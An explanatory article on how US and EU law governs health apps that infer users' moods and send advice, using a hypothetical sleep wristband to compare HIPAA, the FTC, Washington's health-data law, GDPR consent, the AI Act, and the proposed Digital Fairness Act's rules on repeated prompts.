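HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, though many Americans assume it protects anything to do with their health. It usually applies to an app supplied by a hospital, but usually not if a patient downloads the same app from a store. Even when HIPAA applies, the hospital can use the app's data for treatment without asking for separate permission.

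The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can fill part of the gap by acting against unfair or deceptive business practices. A separate FTC rule, updated in 2024, requires many health apps to notify users if someone obtains their data without authorisation, including when the company itself shares it without permission. GoodRx, a medicine discount service, agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2023 after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers and failing to report the disclosures.

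State laws can be stricter. Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting health data they don't need to provide what the customer asked for. It requires separate consent for sharing the data and a signed authorisation for selling it. It also gives people the right to have their data deleted, and explicitly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data. Users in states without such a law depend much more on the promises in a company's privacy policy.

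### A bad week and a diet prompt

Suppose a woman buys a wristband with a sleep app. After three nights of little sleep, the app infers that her mood is low. That evening, it sends her a message saying that people often eat badly when they feel down and suggesting a quick dinner with vegetables. The inference is right and the advice is sound, but she hadn't told anyone how she felt.

| Step | European Union | United States, for an app bought from a store |
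|---|---|---|
| The band records her sleep | Needs explicit consent | In Washington State, needs consent unless the service she asked for requires it; elsewhere depends largely on the company's promises |
| The app infers low mood | Needs consent that covers this purpose | Washington treats the inference as health data; many states have no specific rule |
| The app chooses diet advice | The consent must cover this use too | No specific rule in most states |
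| Her phone buzzes at seven | No general rule on timing or frequency | No general rule on timing or frequency |
| The company keeps the inference | She can withdraw consent and demand deletion | She has a right to deletion in Washington and some other states |
| The company sells the inference | Needs separate explicit consent | Needs a signed authorisation in Washington; the FTC can act on a broken promise |

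In Europe, a user's consent to sleep tracking doesn't cover mood tracking. The company should ask for that consent separately, in words the user can understand, and let her refuse while keeping the sleep graphs. In practice, it may put everything behind one "I agree" button. The user would then have good grounds for a legal complaint, though few people file one over a message about diet.

A patient's legal right to object depends on who provided the app. If a commercial app relies on her consent, she can withdraw that consent rather than object. If a public clinic gave her the app and relies on its public task as the legal basis for using her data, she can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the clinic must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If a message from the app also advertises a paid meal plan, she can object to the marketing without giving a reason.

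The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, which means inferring emotions from biometric data. The Act counts sadness as an emotion but not tiredness. If the band uses her heart rate and movement to infer that she is sad, the company may already have to tell her that such a system is operating, and may face the full high-risk duties from December 2027. The company could argue that the band only detects poor sleep, but a message about feeling down would make that hard to believe.

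The ban on manipulation almost certainly doesn't apply, because the app hasn't deceived her or exposed her to significant harm. The same message could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder, as the failure of the Tessa chatbot suggests. Even then, the ban would apply only if the app used a manipulative technique or exploited a listed vulnerability, and a mistaken dinner suggestion may do neither.

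If a patient has properly consented to the inference and the advice, the company has almost complete control over when and how often it sends the advice, and could do so every evening. She can block the app's notifications on her phone, but the operating system doesn't filter them by content, so she may lose useful reminders along with remarks about her mood.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The closest thing to a limit on how often health apps can send advice is in EU consumer law, which bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email and other remote media. A company that repeatedly pressed a user to renew a subscription could break that rule, but dietary advice, such as a suggestion to eat lentils, isn't a solicitation to buy anything.

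The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the main directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on manipulative and addictive design. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and companies would have 12 months to comply after it entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

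Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similar existing rule covers only online platforms, so many health apps fall outside it. The proposal also blacklists ten practices, including nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes one blacklisted practice as repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This could cover an app that kept asking a user to turn the coach back on. It probably wouldn't cover an app that kept telling the user to go to bed, unless the user had explicitly declined that advice and a court counted the refusal as such a decision.

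Article 17 of the proposal would require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and another on child safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 seems to cover a streak for logging every meal. A message telling someone to go for a walk is harder to classify, because it may annoy them without making them use the app more.

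The proposal would also stop companies from using health data to profile people for advertising. That would protect the woman with the wristband from adverts based on her mood, but not from the company's own unsponsored advice.

Its treatment of vulnerability may help her less. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, not only categories such as age. But the circumstance must be of "such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and three bad nights might not qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness and distress can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them.

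### Should the law require controls?

One argument for leaving prompts to users and the market is that people differ widely in what they want. Two reviewers disagreed about nearly the same notifications from Google, and several users of the sleep coach HealthGuru asked for more prompts. A legal maximum, such as three a day, would be too few for some people and too many for others. Companies also have a reason to respond to complaints, since annoyed customers can leave. About three months after launching its coach, Google let users hide it, though no law required this.

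Opponents also doubt that regulators can define the problem. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and asks whether books and television would also count as addictive if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use. This is a reasonable objection to the word "addictive", but it is weaker against a rule on unwanted prompts, because people can want fewer prompts whether or not they are addicted. Technology companies including Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already covers the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They have a point about data and deception, but the low-mood example suggests that existing law doesn't adequately address the number of messages.

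The case for mandatory controls is that users often can't protect themselves. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and from how much more companies know than their users. Competition also does little to protect a patient whose clinic chose the app. If leaving the app means losing a coaching programme, the patient may put up with messages that would make a customer switch apps.

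Supporters of regulation disagree about whether attention-maximising features should be off by default. In December 2023 the European Parliament called for a digital "right not to be disturbed", according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard. *Digital Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that under EU guidance, online platforms should already turn off push notifications by default for children. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this hard to accept, and points out that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it can't show what most users want.

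Turning health prompts off by default would also remove them for people who would find them useful but never look for the setting. A law that requires more choices can lead to more interruptions. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tedious to refuse that people blamed the privacy rules.

A narrower requirement would avoid most of these objections. The law could require every app that sends health advice to let users limit the number of prompts, block a subject such as weight or mood, and stop a message from the notification itself. The company could still choose the default, and a user who wants forty messages a day could still receive them. A regulator could easily check compliance by setting the limit to two and counting the messages that arrive. The rule would do little for people who never open the settings, unless the app also had to ask them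 after the first week whether they wanted fewer messages.
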